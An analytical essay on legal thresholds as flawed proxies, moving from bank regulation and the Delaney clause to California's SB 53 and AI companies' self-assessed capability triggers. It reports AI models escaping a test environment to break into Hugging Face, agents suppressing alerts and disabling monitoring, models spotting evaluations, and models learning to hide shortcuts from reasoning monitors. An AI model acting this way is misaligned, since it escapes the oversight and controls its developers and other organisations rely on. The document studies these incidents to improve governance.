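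This audit looks for what the Institute for Law & AI calls *governance misspecification*, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The idea comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by finishing the race. The program scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and catching fire.

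Safety researchers distinguish what the designers wanted (the ideal specification), the goal they gave the system (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). In law, these correspond to a rule's purpose, its text and its effects once officials and courts apply it. A mismatch can therefore arise when a rule is drafted or when it is enforced. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act criminalized hundreds of millions of people who shared a password or used social media at work. Courts eventually interpreted it more narrowly, so an auditor who read only the text would have overstated the problem.

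A rule can fail to match its purpose from the start, as Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle did, or drift away from it later, so the auditor also has to work out when each mismatch began.

### A bank below the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to supervise large banks more strictly, so that the failure of one would not endanger the financial system. The act defined large banks as those with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, although the Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most of those banks.

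Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

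Two days later, the government declared that SVB's failure threatened the financial system, and it guaranteed all the bank's deposits. Congress had written the stricter rules to prevent this danger, but SVB was below the threshold for them.

The old $50 billion threshold had covered many harmless banks. The 2018 law freed about two dozen banks from some or all of the stricter rules, and most of them never came close to failing. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had told the Senate in 2015 that banks like his posed no systemic risk and that the threshold should be higher.

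The Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers for ignoring basic risks, and its own supervisors for recognising the bank's weaknesses late and not making it fix them quickly. It also blamed the lighter rules. It estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB's easily sold assets would have been about 9% below the required amount in December 2022 and about 17% below in February 2023. The lighter rules had also delayed the Fed's first stress test of the bank until 2024.

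Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the stricter rules might not have caught SVB's interest-rate risk. The Fed uses stress tests to calculate how a bank would cope with an imagined crisis. Its severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero, in which SVB's bonds would have gained value. The rule on easily sold assets assumed that customers would make withdrawals over 30 days and that many uninsured customers would stay, but SVB's customers tried to withdraw more than 80% of deposits in two days. Barr accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, but he thought they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

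Supervisors could also see the danger without a lower threshold. SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it kept its bonds and changed the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

The audit therefore finds more than one cause. Congress and the Fed deliberately loosened the rules, which isn't drift, and supervisors were slow to enforce those that remained. Total assets is also a weak proxy for a bank's fragility, which depends heavily on who its depositors are and what it has bought with their money. Signature and First Republic, which also had less than $250 billion in assets, failed within two months of SVB. Restoring the $50 billion line would not have brought them under the stricter standards, because those apply to the holding companies that own banks, and neither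 bank had one.

A safeguard designed around a 30-day run had also become outdated for banks of any size, because customers can now move money by phone and spread alarm online. In 2008 the bank Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days, while SVB lost two and a half times as much in one day.

### A zero that came to forbid more

Unlike the bank rules, which Congress loosened by changing a number, the Delaney clause became stricter while its number stayed the same. The clause, part of a 1958 law on food additives, barred any amount of an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, so its threshold was zero.

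Zero was a defensible choice in 1958. Scientists knew of few chemicals that caused cancer and had no reliable way to calculate a safe dose. Their instruments also limited what the clause could forbid in practice. Suppose a food contains 5 parts per billion of a banned chemical. A laboratory that can't detect less than 50 parts per billion finds nothing, so the food stays on sale. Twenty years later, a laboratory that can detect 0.1 parts per billion finds the chemical, and the same food is illegal.

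Chemists went from measuring parts per million to parts per billion and, for some substances, parts per trillion. They also tested many more chemicals on animals, often at very high doses, so the number of forbidden substances grew too.

Pesticides caused the most trouble. Residues on raw food came under a different section of the law, which let regulators weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. But if processing concentrated a residue above the limit for the raw food, the law treated the residue as an additive and the clause applied. The same pesticide could be legal in fresh tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called this the "Delaney paradox". It warned that the clause could keep out new pesticides that were safer than older ones already in use. It estimated that a small risk limit for all foods would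 remove nearly all of the cancer risk from the pesticides it studied.

Regulators tried to correct the mismatch without Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cosmetic dye despite a matching clause for colourings, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court rejected the approval in 1987. The next year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would allow pesticide residues in processed food if the lifetime risk was no more than about one in a million. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court ruled that the EPA had no power to do this, because the clause covered every additive that caused cancer, however small the risk, and only Congress could change that.

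In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and replaced the zero limit with a standard, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure, for both raw and processed food. The EPA still uses a number to apply the standard, generally accepting a lifetime cancer risk of around one in a million, but it can revise that number without a new law.

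Congress had found a different remedy in 1962 for drugs given to farm animals, allowing a cancer-causing drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat. Because the test method is part of the rule, a better instrument makes no difference until regulators approve it.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA also said that the way the dye causes cancer in these rats doesn't occur in humans.

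The Delaney clause had always missed some harms, such as natural carcinogens in food and pesticides that damage nerves. As measurement improved, it caught a growing number of harmless traces. A red line for AI that forbade "any" help with building a weapon would likewise tighten as testers got better at drawing out what models can do.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to City & State PA (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later.

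The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes the purpose of California's SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives developers' incident reports, explains in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that mandatory reporting should give the government and the public timely and accurate information. A model breaking into another company without instructions is important evidence of this kind, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when this happened, the state said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

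The definition of a reportable incident is enough to explain this, because the California Legislature limited "critical safety incidents" to four kinds and none clearly fits.

| What SB 53 makes reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The models broke into another company; no reported injury |
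| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

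A lawyer could argue that models that escape a test environment have deceived their developer. She would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, a vague standard on which she and the state could easily disagree.

The gap can't be explained by the models being unreleased. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, but developers must report incidents whether or not the model has been released. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

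The 10^26 threshold may also have kept the breach from being reportable, as McCandlish of Anthropic suggested, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train the two models. Even if both were below the threshold, lowering it to 10^25 would not have been enough, because the breach would still have had to fit one of the four definitions.

Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and choosing the narrower SB 53. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if nobody had been hurt. But the bill's $100 million cost test might have excluded these two models.

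The gap in SB 53 therefore existed from the start. When Newsom signed the law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. The gap mattered less while escapes like this one were hypothetical.

### Proposed repairs and a lawsuit

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version. It wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thinks such rules could also help OpenAI by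 hindering its competitors.

A definition drafted around the latest incident can easily miss the next one, but an auditor can test this wording on other incidents before anyone enacts it. The wording covers the Hugging Face breach. In October, though, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The wording doesn't clearly cover that, because no outside organisation was the target.

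Newsom's executive order of 18 September sought broader reporting. It told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). This would produce many more reports. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If only five of those incidents were serious, officials would have to read more than 80 reports to find them, but that seems tolerable when the only duty is to send a report.

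No amendment had changed SB 53's definition by the first week of December. The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December lawmakers introduced bills on safety standards, human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, along with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

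California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

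Both laws are standards, so Bonta doesn't have to show that a model exceeded 10^26 operations or that anyone was injured. But a court may take years to decide what the laws required of OpenAI. The suit also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change its practices would matter much more. SB 53 separately requires the company to follow its own published safety framework, a duty that doesn't depend on the definition of an incident.

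California's own monitoring could easily fail to reveal the gap. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that doesn't meet the definition may never appear in those reports. The California Legislature also exempted individual incident reports from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't easily compile a fuller list.

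### Telling drift from ordinary error

Any numeric threshold will misclassify some cases, so a single failure can't show whether the rule is becoming less accurate. Repeating the audit every year or two gives better evidence, because the threshold can wrongly include fewer cases over time while wrongly excluding more, or the reverse.

| Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases caught | Likely explanation | Response |
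|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Ordinary error | Keep the number if the cost is acceptable |
| Rising | Steady or falling | The number has become too lax | Tighten it |
| Steady or falling | Rising | The number has become too strict, like the Delaney clause's zero | Loosen it |
| Rising | Rising | The proxy no longer tracks the harm | Measure something else |

Small samples can be misleading. Suppose lawmakers expect a rule to miss one harmful case in ten, and an auditor finds that it missed three of the last ten. A rule that works as expected will still miss three or more cases in ten about 7% of the time. It would miss six or more in 20 only about 1% of the time, so six misses in 20 would be much stronger evidence of a problem. Serious AI incidents are still rare enough that auditors will need to include near misses to get a useful sample.

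Auditors should also look at what the missed cases have in common. Ten misses with unrelated causes are probably ordinary error, but ten that all involve small models using a lot of inference suggest that the technology has changed in a way the rule doesn't account for. Auditors should then check how far the missed cases fall below the threshold. Any threshold will have some cases just below it, such as a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations when the threshold is 10^26. But if several dangerous models took only 10^24, compute is probably a poor guide to that danger.

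Officials who start working around a rule may have noticed before any auditor that it has drifted from its purpose. The EPA, for example, announced its one-in-a-million exception eight years before Congress changed the law on pesticide residues. But officials may also work around a rule that never fit its purpose, so auditors still need to check when the mismatch started.

A steady error rate may still be too high. If missing one dangerous model does as much harm as imposing unnecessary duties on 500 harmless ones, as in the earlier invented example, a rule that consistently misses one a year may need tightening. Lawmakers can make this easier to judge by recording, when they pass a law, roughly how many misses they expect and would tolerate. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the law might cover too little but gave no figure, so an auditor can't tell whether one unreported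 breach in the law's first year is more than legislators were prepared to accept.

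## Capability triggers that companies assess themselves

California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, but lets those companies decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The leading developers mostly do this with capability triggers, which depend on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. The company writes the trigger, runs the tests and announces the result. Ziosi and others explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the job of verifying those practices.

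### From a threat to a safeguard

A company may worry that its model could help someone with a science degree but no specialist training make a biological weapon. It can't safely test this by having people try to build one, so it asks one group of novices to write a plan with the model's help and another to write one using only the internet. Experts mark both sets of plans. The company chooses a threshold, for example a threefold improvement in the marks, and decides whether the result has reached it. If so, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

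Someone who can write a good plan for a weapon may still be unable to build one, and the cut-off of three is a guess about how much help is too much. The result also has a margin of error, so if the model improves marks 2.5-fold, give or take 0.8, the true figure could be above or below three. A company would then add safeguards if its rule is to do so unless it is sure the model is below the cut-off, but not if its rule is to wait until it is sure the model is above it.

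In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons. It had not established that the model did cross the threshold. In Anthropic's trial, novices with the model scored 63% on average, 2.5 times the 25% average of novices without it.

### A trigger for automated AI research

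Companies also have triggers for models that can do AI research. If AI does much of the work of improving models, other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone has built safeguards against them.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, its models meet this trigger if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which Anthropic defines as double the earlier rate, also meets the trigger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind attached numbers to the same danger in 2025.

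| Company and version | Automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the rate the company would expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen, without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical" level) | An AI research scientist better than any human | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months |
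| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Models could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the rate of 2020–2024 |

A company whose rate of progress had tripled would exceed the thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind but fall well short of OpenAI's, which amounts to a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI also had a lower "High" level, which a model reaches when it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

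"Double the rate" is easy to misapply because gains compound. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

The same example shows how much help researchers would need from AI. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they have to improve three times as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress with no additional computing therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range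 is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten once the easy ideas have run out.

By contrast, AI that doubles researchers' output speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Overall progress then runs at (1 + 1.4) ÷ 2, or 1.2 times the old rate, far from double. A company could truthfully report that its staff get twice as much done without reaching the trigger.

Such reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, concluded from several economic models that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026), though some colleagues disagreed. By the calculation above, that increase alone would make overall progress at least 1.2 times as fast.

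To apply the trigger, a company has to estimate how fast capabilities are improving now, how fast they improved before AI helped much, how fast they would improve today without AI's help, and how much of the difference AI explains. Only the first two estimates can come from test scores, and the third is hypothetical.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to make these estimates between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast,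 Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

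| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The measured acceleration depends as much on the earlier pace as on recent progress. If the index rose 20 points in the past year, that would be twice an earlier pace of 10 points a year but only about 1.4 times a pace of 14. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may have made the later rise look steeper.

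METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That meets this condition in Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

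In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This fits Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would take, but METR rightly treated it as very loose evidence. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the effect just as badly.

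Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but thinks Congress should demand the full version. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite the gaps, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

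### Below the line, then above it

Anthropic had assessed itself against this trigger several times before METR's report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that the risk from automated research was low, and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to provide strong evidence. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

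In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

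The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. But a trigger is either met or not met, and "less than two" allowed the company to report that it was not met.

The answer changed within three months. Early in November, Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, read the published version and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research. The next day Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because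 the first is about one model, while the second rests on the company's overall pace and the models it expects to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about this threat.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this level, including ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all important AI development, and publishing risk reports that an outside expert reviews. A separate column lists what all developers should be able to show, such as security that can resist the best-resourced attackers they are likely to face. Anthropic describes these as recommendations for the industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

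### Learning from evidence or moving the line

The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place. This made the threshold a conditional red line. The policy now demands less and uses the threshold as a trigger.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
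| October 2024 | Sets one threshold for AI research: automating an entry-level researcher's work, or packing two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
| March 2025 | Splits this into two thresholds, each with its own safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Drops sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 24 February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
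| 2 April 2026 | Clarifies that "doubling" refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity |
| By July 2026 | Compares progress with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked in more than two years of using the policy and to fix what had not. Its main argument was that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The April clarification answered readers who had found the wording ambiguous. Later that month, the company also gave the trust that helps to oversee it the power to request outside reviews. In November, it announced that it had met its own threshold, based on models it had not yet built, which a company interested only in avoiding the threshold would be unlikely to do.

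The timing supports a less generous reading. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the ASL-3 safeguards first took effect. On 10 February 2026 it said that ruling out the entry-level research threshold was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and the new table of thresholds starts at automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier teams. The newest baseline, the fastest stretch of past progress, also looks harder to beat because it should be at least as fast as the average.

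Timing alone can't show why Anthropic changed its policy, because a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. The direction of the changes is better evidence. The additions mostly concern reporting and review, while the safeguards that would have constrained the company most became recommendations. Anthropic may be right that acting alone would achieve little, but that is an argument about competitors, not a finding from testing its models.

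A company that wanted to show it was rewording a threshold because it had learned something could announce the new wording before it knew how its next model would score. It could also publish each model's results under both the old and new wording for a year or so. If Anthropic had kept the entry-level threshold in its policy alongside the replacement, outsiders could now see whether its models had passed the old threshold.

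### Banks that rated their own loans

Banking regulators have let banks measure their own risk for much longer, and economists have been able to check the results. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the fixed weights of the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank typically needed at least €8 of capital for every €100 lent to a company without a credit rating. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could instead calculate the amount from its own model's estimate of how likely each borrower was to default.

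Suppose a borrower has a 1.5% chance of defaulting within a year. With the usual assumptions, the Basel formula requires about €8.45 of capital per €100 lent. If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.5%, the requirement falls to about €5.57, a third less.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German records of individual loans to see whether banks took advantage of this. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups within a bank, instead of comparing banks that differed in many other ways.

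Actual default rates on loans under the banks' own models were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. These loans also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under fixed weights, yet they required less capital. The banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the additional risk and left it out of the figures they gave regulators. Capital requirements fell for large banks, which could afford to build models, and these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones.

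AI companies have a similar reason to be lenient with themselves, but a similar bias would be much harder to detect. The researchers could detect the banks' bias because they knew which of thousands of loans had defaulted, whereas an AI company makes only a few judgments a year, about events that may never happen. AI companies also write their own thresholds and choose their own tests, while the banks couldn't change the capital formula and needed approval to use a model.

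Banks and AI companies also have different incentives. A bank can hold less capital whenever it understates the risk of a loan, even slightly. An AI company gains from a low estimate of its model's capabilities only near the threshold, where the estimate determines whether the threshold has been met. It may even gain from a high estimate, because rapid progress attracts investors. Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold, and hiding a serious risk in a prospectus can also lead to lawsuits. The German results are a good reason to check companies' assessments, but they don't show whether an AI company will overestimate or underestimate.

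Regulators let banks keep using their own models but limited how far those models could lower capital requirements. Under rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total requirement may not fall below 72.5% of the amount required under the fixed weights. If every loan were like the one in the example, the minimum would be €5.80 per €100, slightly more than the €5.57 from the optimistic model. An AI law could similarly require a few safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, regardless of the company's own assessment, and use the company's tests only to determine whether to add more.

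### Tests that tell less than they used to

A capability trigger also depends on tests that can separate a dangerous model from a safe one, and several kinds of test are getting worse at this. Some have become too easy, which researchers call saturation. If one model solves 47 of 50 tasks and the next solves 49, the second may be slightly or vastly better, since neither could have scored more than 50. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August assessment of "not yet twice as fast" because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, a commenter had already noted that an Anthropic system card described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation.

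A saturated test can't show that a model is below a threshold, so the company has to rely on surveys, interviews and its own judgment. The trigger still contains a number, but deciding whether a model has reached it becomes more like applying a standard.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to explore 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a trap would pass the behaviour tests and could still cause harm in use. This also makes capability tests less reliable, because developers usually assume that a model is trying its best and rely partly on behaviour tests to justify that assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)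 lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

Developers can look for some of these problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make that evidence less reliable. If a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a check without doing the task, also applies to the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. For example, a model that took 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentioned 30 of them might, after the penalty, take 38 and mention only 10.

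Counting only admissions would suggest that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, when they had fallen by 5% and the hidden ones had risen from 10 to 28. This would be another case of Goodhart's law. Outsiders couldn't detect the problem from the admissions alone, so a company's test results are more useful if the company also reports what it rewarded and penalised in training.

### When a company's own rule becomes law

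Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Before then, a company that ignored its own safety policy faced few consequences beyond embarrassment. A framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, but the company chooses the thresholds. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

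In September 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. It committed to assess each new model's risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

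OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. It said the newer document explains how those practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped models demonstrated in July.

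The allegation that the tiers are missing looks strong, because anyone can see that OpenAI's published reports don't include them. The allegation that OpenAI broke the law is weaker, because the company may have assigned tiers internally, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI promised in its framework to publish them. Even if all three releases were violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

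The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had been specific. If the framework had said that the company would "assess models for relevant risks as appropriate", nobody could have pointed to a missing tier. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of the law that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". A company's lawyers could therefore advise it to set fewer rules. Anthropic's "double the rate of progress" is unusually precise, which allowed METR to object in November that 1.97 was better described as roughly two than as less than two.

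Companies can also keep precise triggers out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI also has one framework for the law and another that it treats as the foundation. To enforce one of these triggers, a prosecutor would first have to show that the trigger belonged to the legal framework or that the company had misled the public about following it.

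Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a trigger must include and letting the company choose the details. They could require each framework to name the test, the cut-off score, the margin of error and the safeguard that follows, and require the company to publish the result for every model it releases. A company could still choose a lax cut-off, but readers could compare it with those of its rivals. Brundage and colleagues would add outside auditors, because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

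## Quantitative red lines

A company that crosses a capability trigger usually has to add safeguards or publish a report. Some proposals would instead ban a model once a number passes a set value, which gives developers much more to gain from staying just under it. In the earlier invented example, unnecessary duties cost a developer 2 million, while a ban destroyed 500 million in value. A developer slightly above the line would therefore gain 250 times as much by getting below it if the line triggered a ban rather than those duties.

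A developer would have more reason to dispute the measurement if crossing the threshold meant a ban. The European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates matters little when crossing 10^25 operations only adds duties. Under a ban, the same margin could let an honest developer keep a model that the law was meant to prohibit.

A red line also needs someone willing to enforce it, which is often risky for the enforcer. A regulator risks little by fining a company for a late report, but stopping a training run on which a company has spent a billion dollars invites lawsuits and political pressure. A government that enforces a treaty may have to threaten sanctions or war.

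### Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium

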